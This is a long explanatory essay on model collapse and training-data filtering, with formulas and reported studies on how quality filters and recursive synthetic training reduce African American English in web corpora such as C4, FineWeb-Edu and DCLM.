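Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other they added the new ones to all the earlier data. They trained a new model from scratch each time and measured its loss on test stories, meaning how badly it predicted them.

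| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement | Tenth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

When the researchers kept the original stories and added synthetic text to them, the models got slightly better, probably because each one trained on more text for more steps. Dataset size alone doesn't explain why this worked better than replacing the stories. When the researchers replaced them with a purely synthetic set that grew to the same size, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18.

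The experiment used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so it shows the value of keeping an original dataset rather than human text in particular. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also applied no filter and left human selection of generated data to future work, so their results don't cover filtering, the step that removes most dialect.

Their image experiment is more relevant to rare forms. They trained generators on CelebA, the celebrity photographs Wyllie and colleagues used in the chain where men disappeared. Replacement again reduced the output to a single type of face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, and test error rose slowly.

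The generator trained on accumulated data rarely produced glasses or hats unprompted, but it could still reproduce them accurately when the researchers gave it a photograph that contained them. A language model could lose a dialect in the same way. It might continue a passage in AAE competently but almost never start one.

### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their main result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from real data. Each later model learns from data that its predecessors labelled, with new random noise added in every round. If all the data accumulate in equal batches, the expected error of the nth model is

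error = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here C = σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the first model's error, where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples in a batch. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow. Under replacement, the error is C × n. The tenth model's error is therefore about 1.55C with accumulation and 10C with replacement.

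The squares arise because each new batch is diluted by the earlier data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the learned weights a tenth as far as it would alone, and it contributes a hundredth as much to the squared error.

Random errors in different rounds partly cancel, but a filter that penalizes AAE shifts the data in the same direction every time, so its effects add up roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. That sum grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so the bound on random error does not apply to a systematic loss of dialect.

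Average error is also a poor measure of how well a model handles a rare dialect. Suppose AAE makes up 0.18% of the test text and a model's loss on it rises by 4, about as much as the overall loss rose for the low-temperature GPT-2 after three rounds of replacement. The average loss over all text would rise by only about 0.007. In the accumulation experiment, the general improvement from extra training would have hidden a change that small.

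### The dialect share in three regimes

The following calculations use a relative retention of r = 0.7 for a rare dialect. They assume that each model reproduces the dialect share of its training data exactly, so m = 1, and that the filter's bias against the dialect is the same in every round. Each share is given as a percentage of the dialect's share in human text.

**Replacement.** Each round multiplies the share by 0.7, as in the rⁿ rule. Ten rounds leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

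**Accumulation.** Start with one unfiltered batch of human text and add an equal batch of filtered synthetic text in each round. Let A be the dialect share of the corpus when it contains n batches. The next model writes dialect at the rate A, and the filter reduces this to rA. Averaging the new batch with the n old ones gives

next A = (nA + rA) / (n + 1) = A × (n + r) / (n + 1)

With A = 1 for the human batch, the share after ten rounds is 1.7/2 × 2.7/3 × … × 10.7/11, or about 53%. It keeps falling without levelling off. For a large number of batches N, it is close to 1.1 × N^(−0.3), a power law that halves the share each time the number of batches grows tenfold. The share would be about 28% after 100 rounds and 14% after 1,000. Losing 95% of it would take roughly 30,000 rounds, compared with eight or nine under replacement.

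**A constant fraction of fresh human text.** Suppose a fraction *a* of each new corpus is new human writing, the rest comes from the previous model, and the developer filters everything. If s is the previous corpus's dialect share as a fraction of the human share, then

next s = r × (a + (1 − a)s)

The share stops changing when both sides are equal, which happens at

s = ra / (1 − r(1 − a))

The floor is about 54% when half of each corpus is fresh human text and about 19% when a tenth is. The share approaches this floor quickly because each round multiplies the remaining gap by r(1 − a). Even when a tenth of each corpus is fresh, the share is within one percentage point of the floor after ten rounds.

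The table also shows what happens if models write dialect at half the rate at which it appears in their training data.

| Source of the training text | After 10 rounds, m = 1 | After 100 rounds, m = 1 | After 10 rounds, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 3% | almost nothing | 0.003% |
| Accumulation in equal batches | 53% | 28% | 23% |
| Half fresh human text | 54% | 54% | 42% |
| One-tenth fresh human text | 20% | 19% | 10% |

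Accumulation protects the dialect well over any realistic number of generations, but only if the batches stay roughly equal in size. If each round added as much synthetic text as had been collected before it, the dialect's share would fall by 15% per round, leaving about 20% of the original share after ten rounds.

The result also depends on the developer not refiltering the old text. Suppose a percentage cutoff or a new classifier removes a further 30% of the dialect, relative to other text, from the entire accumulated corpus in every round. Each round then deletes more of the dialect from the retained human pages, and the dialect's share falls to 3% after ten rounds, as it does under replacement.

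A constant r is pessimistic if the filter has a fixed cutoff, because synthetic text modelled on pages that passed the filter may pass almost untouched. If filtering removed 30% of the dialect text from fresh human data and none from synthetic data, the dialect's share would settle at 70% of its original level for any value of *a* above zero, the same level as after a single filtering.

The share of AAE in a corpus can fall even as the number of AAE documents rises. For example, a corpus might start with 100,000 human documents, 1,000 of them (1%) in AAE. After ten rounds of accumulation, it has 1.1 million documents, about 5,800 of them (0.5%) in AAE, though models wrote all but 1,000 of these. Whether the next model benefits depends on how much of the corpus it trains on. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied the case where each model trains on a sample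 of the accumulated data. A sample of 100,000 documents from this corpus would contain about 530 in AAE, only about 90 of them written by people.

### Mixing human text with selected output

Ferbach and colleagues' result on repeated selection from a model's own output has a counterpart for mixed data, and the floor for a constant fraction of fresh text is a special case of it. In each round, the next model learns from reference text, such as human writing, and from selected samples of the current model's output:

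next p(x) = a × human p(x) + (1 − a) × current p(x) × H(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of a sample x, and H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies it. Ferbach and colleagues write the human fraction *a* as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the ratio of selected synthetic text to human text.

If a fraction *a* of the training data is unfiltered human text, every kind of text keeps at least *a* times its share of human text, however badly it scores, because model-written text can only add to this amount. For example, if a tenth of the training data is unfiltered human text, a dialect keeps at least 10% of its human share, even if selection rejects every dialect sample the model writes.

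A milder penalty gives a higher floor. If selection always multiplies the dialect's share by *r*, the share settles at *a* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*)). With *r* = 0.7, this is 77% when *a* is 0.5 and 27% when *a* is 0.1. Filtering the human text as well multiplies both figures by 0.7, which gives the 54% and 19% found above.

In their general model, H(x) can change over time because a sample competes with the rest of the current output. If mainstream text varies in quality, selection makes the better mainstream text more common, so the dialect faces stronger competition. The floor could then fall below 27%, though not below 10%.

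Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mixture's average reward stays above that of the reference text whenever rewards vary, so adding human text does not undo the selection. They also prove a limit on how far the mixture can drift from the reference text. The limit applies when selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of samples compared at a time. For example, if people choose between two samples and a third of the training data is selected output, no kind of text can more than double its original share.

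That cap on drift does not protect a dialect, because it limits gains but not losses. If a dialect appears in 0.18% of documents, mainstream text could replace it entirely by growing less than 0.2%. The dialect survives in this model because the human text contains it.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 images, using two parts real data to one part selected output. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares while the average reward rose and then levelled off. But each class began with about a tenth of the images, so the test did not include anything as rare as AAE on the web.

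### Rare words with and without fresh text

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested how much fresh human text it takes to preserve rare words. One experiment trained models on three-word sequences from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for 12 generations. The other used OPT-125M, a small language model, and Wikipedia text for ten generations. In both, Le counted how many words outside the 1,000 most common still appeared in the training corpus, compared with the first corpus.

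| Training data in each generation | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|
| Only synthetic text | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 89% |
| All past text kept | 100% | not reported |

Any amount of fresh text stopped the decline at some level, as the formula for the floor predicts. OPT-125M probably kept more words because every generation started from the original pretrained model, which could already produce many of them.

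These percentages overstate how well a dialect's share would be preserved, because Le counted a word as present if it occurred even once. A fresh sample making up 10% of the Darwin corpus contained 15% of the rare words by itself. Keeping all past text scores 100% almost by definition because no old words are removed, but those words can still become a steadily smaller share of the text. In the accumulation example, the dialect's share fell by nearly half even though no human documents were removed.

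Le also tested filters, but only on purely synthetic text. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained when the filter kept the half of OPT-125M's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, compared with 57% when it kept a random half. This supports the concern that selecting for typical text speeds up the loss, but it does not show how well fresh human text would offset the effect of such a filter.

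### Lasting harm from a small synthetic fraction

In *Strong model collapse* (2025), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues dispute that mixing in human text solves the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as saying that collapse generally persists "as long as the fraction of training data which is synthetic does not vanish". If so, even a small fixed fraction of synthetic data would keep harming models as the total amount of data grew.

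Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model trained on mixed data with one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Both groups could be right if a model trained on mixed data stays worse than one trained only on real data but doesn't get worse with each generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) credits Kazdan and colleagues with finding that training on accumulated data still gives a poorer final model than training only on real data.

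The floor on the dialect share likewise depends on *a* and r but not on the size of the corpus, so collecting ten times as much text in the same proportions leaves the shortfall unchanged. A small synthetic fraction, however, barely lowers the floor. With r = 0.7, the floor is 70% of the human share if there is no synthetic text, 69.8% if 1% of each corpus is synthetic, and about 68% if 10% is. There is a serious argument that small synthetic fractions matter for general accuracy, but the dialect share depends much more on the filter until synthetic text makes up a large part of the corpus.

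### Human text that has already lost its dialect

A more serious objection is that developers often filter human text before retaining it. The accumulation example started with an unfiltered human batch. If the filter had also reduced the dialect's share of that batch by 30%, every figure in the example would be 30% lower, and about 37% of the original share would remain after ten rounds instead of 53%.

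Stricter filters leave much less dialect text to retain. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American English (AAE) is 200 times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in RedPajama-v2. A developer who added FineWeb-Edu to every future corpus would retain human text but almost no AAE.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there is little need to set human text aside, because the leading laboratories have already collected it. For dialect, this argument holds only if the laboratories stored the raw pages, which they could filter again with a different standard, rather than just the pages that passed. Schaeffer and colleagues also list better filtering among the trends that make collapse less likely, citing Penedo and colleagues' work as an example. Such filtering may well improve average performance, but in FineWeb-Edu it removed nearly all the AAE. Old crawls in public archives provide some protection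 against this loss, as would collections reserved for dialect.

### Who writes the next batch

The floor also assumes that people keep supplying the same fraction of new text. Le argues that this supply depends on the models, because people who can ask a model may stop finding things out and writing them down.

Le's argument adapts Rogers' paradox, an old puzzle about imitation. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1, and the effort of finding it oneself reduces that value by 0.3. People will prefer to ask a model, which takes no effort, as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. As more people ask, less of the next corpus is original and the next model is less accurate. Accuracy stops falling at 70%, because finding the answer oneself is then equally worthwhile. At that point people are no better off on average than without the model.

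If 5% of facts change between generations and copying is otherwise perfect, fresh text settles at about 12% of the corpus in this example. The floor for a dialect would then be about 22% of its human share, again with r = 0.7. Text published directly by models increases the share of people who would have to keep finding things out for themselves to maintain that 12%. If such text made up 60% of the corpus, the share would be about 31%.

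Le tested these results in simulations but not with real users, and the comparison with dialect is loose. People go back to finding things out for themselves when a model's wrong answers cause enough trouble. When an assistant replaces the habitual *be* with a standard verb, the writer usually has no wrong answer to notice, so a falling supply of AAE might not correct itself. But much written AAE is conversation, which people don't write to look up facts and may not want to delegate.

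If fresh human text shrank to 1% of each corpus, the formula would still give a floor, but it would be 2.3% of the human share, slightly less than would remain after ten rounds of complete replacement.

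## How much dialect text filters remove

Most of the calculations so far have used an r of 0.7, which is close to the measured value for C4's word list. However, one strict quality classifier appears to have an r of about 0.03. A filter that severe removes nearly all of a dialect in a single pass, so any compounding afterwards makes little practical difference.

### The C4 word list

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list removed about 30 million of that version's 395 million documents, or 7.6%, leaving 365 million in C4.

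Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect using a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. The classifier gives each document a probability of being in AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or an "other" category, and they assigned each document to its most probable category. The last column of the table is calculated from their removal rates.

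| Category | Removed by the word list | Retention relative to White-aligned text |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 1 |

AAE has an r of about 0.63 when compared with all other documents together. Deas and colleagues later applied the same classifier to the same two versions of C4. They counted 447,032 AAE documents without the word list and 280,604 with it. Filtering with the list therefore kept about 63% of the AAE documents and 92% of the others, which gives the r of about 0.68 cited earlier. The agreement between the two papers is only partly reassuring, because both rely on the same classifier, which often mislabels web text.

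The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. C4's filter removes any document that contains even one listed word, so longer documents are more likely to be removed. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept, as calculated from the published token and document counts.

Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

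The same study also measured how strongly mentions of gender identities, sexual orientations, races and religions were associated with removal. These associations aren't removal rates, so they can't be compared directly with the 42% for AAE. The association was strongest for words such as *lesbian*, *gay* and *bisexual*. In a manually reviewed sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning *lesbian* and 36% of those mentioning *gay* were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

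These percentages also mean that most of the sampled documents were offensive or sexual, and some of the AAE that the list removed was objectionable text that a careful developer might have left out anyway. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics judge texts that contained features of the dialect. In C4, the speakers considered 28.9% of these texts inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. In the version without the word list, both figures were above 40%. The speakers hardly agreed with each other on either question, so three other speakers might have given quite different figures.

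The word list also changed the grammar of the AAE that remained. Deas and colleagues used a program to detect 17 grammatical features of the dialect, and all of them became rarer in AAE documents after filtering. The missing copula was the most common feature without the word list, but much less common with it. Documents with these features must therefore have been removed more often than the average r of 0.68 suggests. The list does not consider grammar, so the likely reason is that these features and the listed words often occur in the same texts, such as song lyrics and informal posts.

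An r of 0.68 also covers only the last part of C4's filtering. The builders started with 1.1 billion English documents, and their other rules removed almost two-thirds of them before the word list had any effect. For example, they deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and documents with fewer than five sentences. Lyrics and casual posts often fail both tests, so these rules probably reduced AAE's share of the data too, but Dodge and colleagues analysed only the word list.

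### AAE in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues estimated the share of AAE in 12 open corpora and in a version of C4 made without its word-list filter. For the four largest corpora, they examined a random 250-gigabyte sample of each.

| Corpus | Documents examined | AAE documents | AAE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
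| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 without word list | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
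| RedPajama (first version) | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

Two of the published percentages do not match the counts beside them. Dividing the counts gives about 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix. The researchers may have averaged over files of different sizes. The RedPajama-v2 estimate is imprecise in any case, with a published margin of error of ±0.09 percentage points.

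Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the population, citing an estimate that 80% of African Americans, or about 10% of all Americans, speak AAE. Even RedPajama-v2 falls far below that share, but the gap between 10% and 0.18% is a poor measure of what filters remove. Many AAE speakers write mainstream English in most of what they publish, and people in many other countries also write English web pages, so there is no reason to expect a raw crawl to contain close to 10% AAE.

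Comparing corpora with one another is more useful. Three of the four with the lowest shares of dialect text are DCLM-Baseline, the first RedPajama and FineWeb-Edu, whose builders all selected web pages with a learned quality classifier. The fourth is OpenWebText, which used popularity on Reddit as its filter by collecting pages that users had linked to and voted for. Other factors also make corpora differ. FineWeb, which has not been through the educational classifier used to make FineWeb-Edu, has only a quarter of RefinedWeb's share.

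### A thirtyfold loss in one pass

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu provide the clearest comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb. AAE makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, so one pass through the educational classifier seems to have cut its share about thirtyfold (an r of about 0.03). Under the compounding rule, ten rounds of filtering at r = 0.7 would reduce the share by about as much.

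The FineWeb figure comes from a sample of 38 million documents out of 48.6 billion. If the sampled files are typical of the rest, the margin of error puts the reduction between about 26-fold and 40-fold. FineWeb would then have about 13 million AAE documents, of which FineWeb-Edu kept roughly one in 840, compared with about one in 27 of all documents.

The estimate for DCLM-Baseline is rougher because Deas and colleagues did not measure the raw pool that its builders filtered. If that pool had the same share of AAE as RedPajama-v2, r for the whole process would be about 0.06, or between 0.03 and 0.12 depending on which figure for RedPajama-v2 is right. Two strict classifiers with different criteria for good text may therefore have reduced AAE by a factor of at least eight.

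The classifier selects for educational content, and much of the AAE on the web is in song lyrics, forum posts and other casual writing. It would reject most such pages in mainstream English too, so an r of 0.03 doesn't mean that it penalizes AAE grammar thirtyfold.

An invented example shows how the effects of genre and dialect can combine. Suppose the classifier keeps 3.7% of all pages but only 0.2% of lyrics and casual posts in mainstream English, and that all the AAE pages are lyrics and casual posts, of which the classifier keeps 0.12%. Then r is about 0.03 relative to all pages but 0.6 relative to mainstream pages of the same genre, so most of the loss comes from genre and a smaller part from dialect. Finding the actual split would require comparing AAE and mainstream pages of the same genre and on the same subjects.

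Whatever the cause, a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu gets almost no AAE in training, and the little it gets may be unusual. The one FineWeb-Edu example that Deas and colleagues print describes herbal remedies in heavily respelled speech (*dey use fuh stomach troubles*), which is hardly typical of how AAE speakers write online.

### Sixteen filters compared

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on two sets of 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2. The dialect classifier had rated each document in one set at least 80% likely to be AAE, and each document in the other at least 80% likely to be White-aligned English. Some of the filters identified English or detected toxic text, while others judged quality with small classifiers, perplexity or a large language model. Thirteen filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave AAE lower scores on average, so a pipeline can remove more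 AAE than White-aligned English before and after quality filtering as well as during it.

These results don't provide a value of r, because the researchers compared average scores without applying a cutoff. The same gap in scores can produce very different losses depending on the cutoff. With the gap of half a standard deviation assumed in earlier examples, r ranges from about 0.87 for a developer who keeps the top 90% of documents to 0.37 for one who keeps the top 10%.

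Two of the Wikipedia-based filters favor AAE, which is hard to reconcile with AAE's share of the corpora. One of the two appears to be the classifier used to build the first RedPajama, yet AAE makes up only 0.007% of that corpus.

Mislabelled documents may explain why the two filters appear to favour AAE. The examples of supposed AAE that Deas and colleagues print from the first RedPajama are a list of rappers' names and an album's track listing. Such text is common on Wikipedia, so a classifier trained on Wikipedia could rate it highly and still rate a real conversation in AAE poorly. If so, the filters favour pages about hip-hop rather than the dialect itself.

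In a second experiment, the researchers compared three kinds of AAE: transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. How much AAE the filters keep therefore depends on the kind a crawl contains, and most of them will remove more of it if it is mainly lyrics than if it is everyday speech.

The test covers filters that developers had introduced by 2024, including the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. It predates Olmo 3 and Reflection AI's Beam model, so it doesn't show how the classifiers used to filter those models' training data treat AAE.

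### Subject, style and the writer's background

Two earlier studies help explain why genre matters so much, though neither measured dialect. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web text. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools.

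Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores. The individual effects were small. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by one point for each doubling of local home values, or for each 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with a college degree. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

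The researchers also tested whether a school's racial make-up was related to how the filter scored its newspaper. The estimated difference between a school with no Black students and one with only Black students was less than one point and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that such filters treat African American English (AAE) fairly, because students and their teachers probably edit school newspapers into mainstream English, and a filter can penalize AAE heavily without penalizing Black writers who use mainstream English.

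Subject and style had much larger effects. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered the score by about 5 points, and each doubling of an article's length raised it by about 9.

Some of the gap that Deas and colleagues found could come from document length rather than from the words or grammar of AAE. Their mainstream documents were about 54% longer on average than their AAE documents, and that difference alone would add 5 or 6 points on the GPT-3 filter's scale. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from school opinion pieces to general web text.

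The filter's scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 74 points, while essays about whether to travel in a group with a guide averaged 5. An essay's topic mattered far more to its score than the examiner's grade did. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. Song lyrics, which resemble poetry more than news, would probably score low on this filter in any dialect.

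In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied web pages more generally. They collected 10.3 million websites with pages about their creators, and used those pages to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. They did not examine race, because people seldom state it on such pages and guesses could introduce errors.

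One of their tests used rules that developers wrote for the Gopher language model and later reused for other models. These rules check simple properties such as length, repetition and the number of symbols. They removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. The relative retention of the fashion pages was about 0.65, close to the value for AAE under C4's word list. Differences between regions were much smaller. The rules removed 31% of pages from sites linked to Eastern Asia and 26% from sites linked to Northern Europe, a relative retention of 0.93.

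Rules that ignore meaning can thus produce an r of 0.65 for a subject, which is another reason to compare AAE with mainstream text of the same kind. The fashion sites lost so many pages partly because a product page with photographs may contain little text besides names and sizes. Similarly, a page of AAE lyrics could fail a repetition rule because of its chorus.

Lucy and colleagues also found that language identification can miss English from some parts of the world. Their data understates these losses because it includes only pages that an earlier language identifier had rated as probably English. The values of r for C4's word list have the same limitation. C4's builders kept a page only if a language identifier was at least 99% sure it was English, so they never applied the word list to AAE pages that failed this test. Relative retention for the whole pipeline could therefore be lower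 than 0.63.

### The choice of sources

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAE's representation more than filtering does. In the second filter experiment, most filters gave relatively high scores to transcribed conversations in AAE, but few such transcripts are online. They argue that a corpus built from the web will therefore contain little everyday AAE regardless of filtering.

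In the same study, only about 5% of C4's AAE documents matched a site on a list of some 99,000 popular websites, and most of those came from entertainment sites, including ones that publish lyrics. Across all the corpora, 17% of the AAE documents appeared in more than one corpus, so a developer who combines corpora gets less additional AAE than the separate counts suggest.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than theirs because it compared AAE conversations with other kinds of AAE, not with conversations in mainstream English. A filter could score AAE conversations above AAE lyrics but well below mainstream English conversations.

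Filtering appears to account for much of the difference in African American English (AAE) shares between existing web corpora. Six of the 12 corpora come entirely from Common Crawl, yet their AAE shares vary by a factor of up to 200. Different crawls and sampling errors may explain some of that range, but the shares in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ by a factor of about 30 even though FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb.

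A dialect's share of the filtered corpus is its share of the source text multiplied by r. If AAE makes up 0.03% of the source, a filter with an r of 0.03 leaves it with about 0.0009% of the corpus. Doubling the AAE in the source would raise this to only about 0.0018%, while switching to a filter with an r of 0.68 would raise it to about 0.02%. But changing the filter can't add the everyday conversation missing from the crawl, so a developer who wants a model to learn more than lyrics and tweets would still need other sources.

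## What later training corpora are made of

A filter's bias compounds only if the next corpus includes text that has already passed a filter, or text generated by a model trained on such text. Open corpora have published sources, so outsiders can trace how often this happens.

### Fresh crawls and inherited corpora

Common Crawl supplies at least 78% of the documents in 10 of the 12 corpora that Deas and colleagues surveyed. C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline all started from its raw archive. Guilherme Penedo was first author of both the RefinedWeb and FineWeb papers, but the FineWeb team reprocessed the crawls instead of building on RefinedWeb. FineWeb could therefore include AAE pages that RefinedWeb's filters had removed.

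Other corpora include text that was already filtered for an earlier one. The first RedPajama corpus and Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo model, both include C4 as well as pages their builders took directly from Common Crawl. A page removed by C4's word list could still enter either corpus among those other pages. Olmo-mix, the main corpus for OLMo 2, has fewer other sources through which a removed page could enter, because most of its text comes from DCLM-Baseline.

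FineWeb has become a popular starting point for later corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, GneissWeb and part of the data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new Japanese model. To avoid the restrictions that came with Llama's ratings of FineWeb pages, the model's developers had an open-source model rate the same 450,000 or so pages with the same prompt. They otherwise followed the FineWeb-Edu procedure. The new version might include pages that FineWeb-Edu rejected, but not pages that FineWeb had already removed. Since pages are still rated for educational value, the new classifier will probably remove most lyrics and casual posts too.

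*UltraX* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, describes a much stricter selection from FineWeb. For one of its test sets, the researchers used a document filter called ProX to choose 20 billion tokens from a sample of about 350 billion, or less than 6%.

| Corpus | Starting text | Earlier filtered corpora in its line |
|---|---|---|
| C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-v2, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline | Raw Common Crawl | None |
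| RedPajama (first version), Dolma | Raw Common Crawl and C4 | One, for the C4 part |
| FineWeb-Edu, GneissWeb, LLM-jp-4's rescored FineWeb | FineWeb | One |
| Olmo-mix | Mostly DCLM-Baseline | One |
| English web text for A.X K2 | Mainly Nemotron-CC v2.1 | One |
| Edu-QuRating's corpus | FineWeb-Edu | Two |

The longest line in the table has three filtering stages. Under the compounding rule, three filters with an r of 0.7 would leave about 34% of a dialect's original share, a serious loss but not near elimination. The educational classifier in the middle of that line appears to have caused a far larger loss by itself.

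Developers who inherit a corpus can still train on new human writing. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes updating the model's English text by moving to a version of Nemotron-CC with more recent crawls. Another team had already filtered that text, and the A.X K2 developers also have their own rules and quality model, so an AAE page may have to pass both teams' filters.

### Machine-written pages in the crawl

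A fresh crawl also brings in text written by models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained text that a model had written or edited.

Other estimates range from 10% to about half. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only newly published pages from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes the company Graphite's analysis of 65,000 pages. The roughly 30% figure that Jarvis and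 colleagues cite comes from Spennemann (2025).

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 crawl | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 crawl | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages in that crawl from after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
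| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | Newly published articles, late 2024 to 2025 | about 50% |
| Spennemann | Text on the internet, 2025 | about 30% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. A crawl contains many pages from before ChatGPT, so AI text makes up a smaller share of all pages than of new ones. Dolezal and colleagues took the oldest archived copy of each page, which excludes most of the old web. Graphite counted only articles, which are easy to generate in bulk. In Graphite's later figures, which Visokay and colleagues summarize, the AI share of new articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all pages can still rise, because new pages gradually replace old ones in the crawl.

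The two 35% figures are not directly comparable, because one describes pages that were new in mid-2025 and the other covers all pages dated since late 2022 that were still online in July 2026. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study by Bestvater and colleagues, only 10–15% of pages in each crawl sample carried a publication date. The dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

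Spennemann's estimate relies on how often words that ChatGPT favours appear online, which is a less reliable guide. Bestvater and colleagues counted a set of such words, including *delve* and *tapestry*, on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, but was still 26 in the first half of 2026. Over those last two years, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, an increase that a method tracking only the words would have missed.

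Detector errors also matter. If a detector's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the fraction of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI pages that it catches. Visokay and colleagues used separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false positives on 30 crawls from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. For the detection rate, they had to rely on collections of text known to be AI-generated. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught 72% of the AI texts in one large English collection but only 36% of the non-English AI texts.

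Their published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow, because nobody knows how well those detection rates apply to real web pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts that resembled the detector's training data, and say that including them would have lowered the estimate by roughly 20%.

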